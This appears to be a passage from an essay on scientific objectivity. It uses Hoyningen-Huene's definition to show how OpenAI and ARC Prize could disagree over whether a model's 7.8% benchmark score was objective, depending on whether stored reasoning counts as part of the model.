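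Hoyningen-Huene's definition of objectivity does not settle what belongs to the object, which we have to know before we can remove what the observer has added to a report. He accepts that this varies with the context. In everyday life a sweater is blue, while for a physicist its surface only absorbs and reflects light of certain wavelengths. OpenAI and ARC Prize could both accept his definition and still disagree about whether GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% was an objective report of its ability, because only one of them counted the model's stored reasoning as part of the model.
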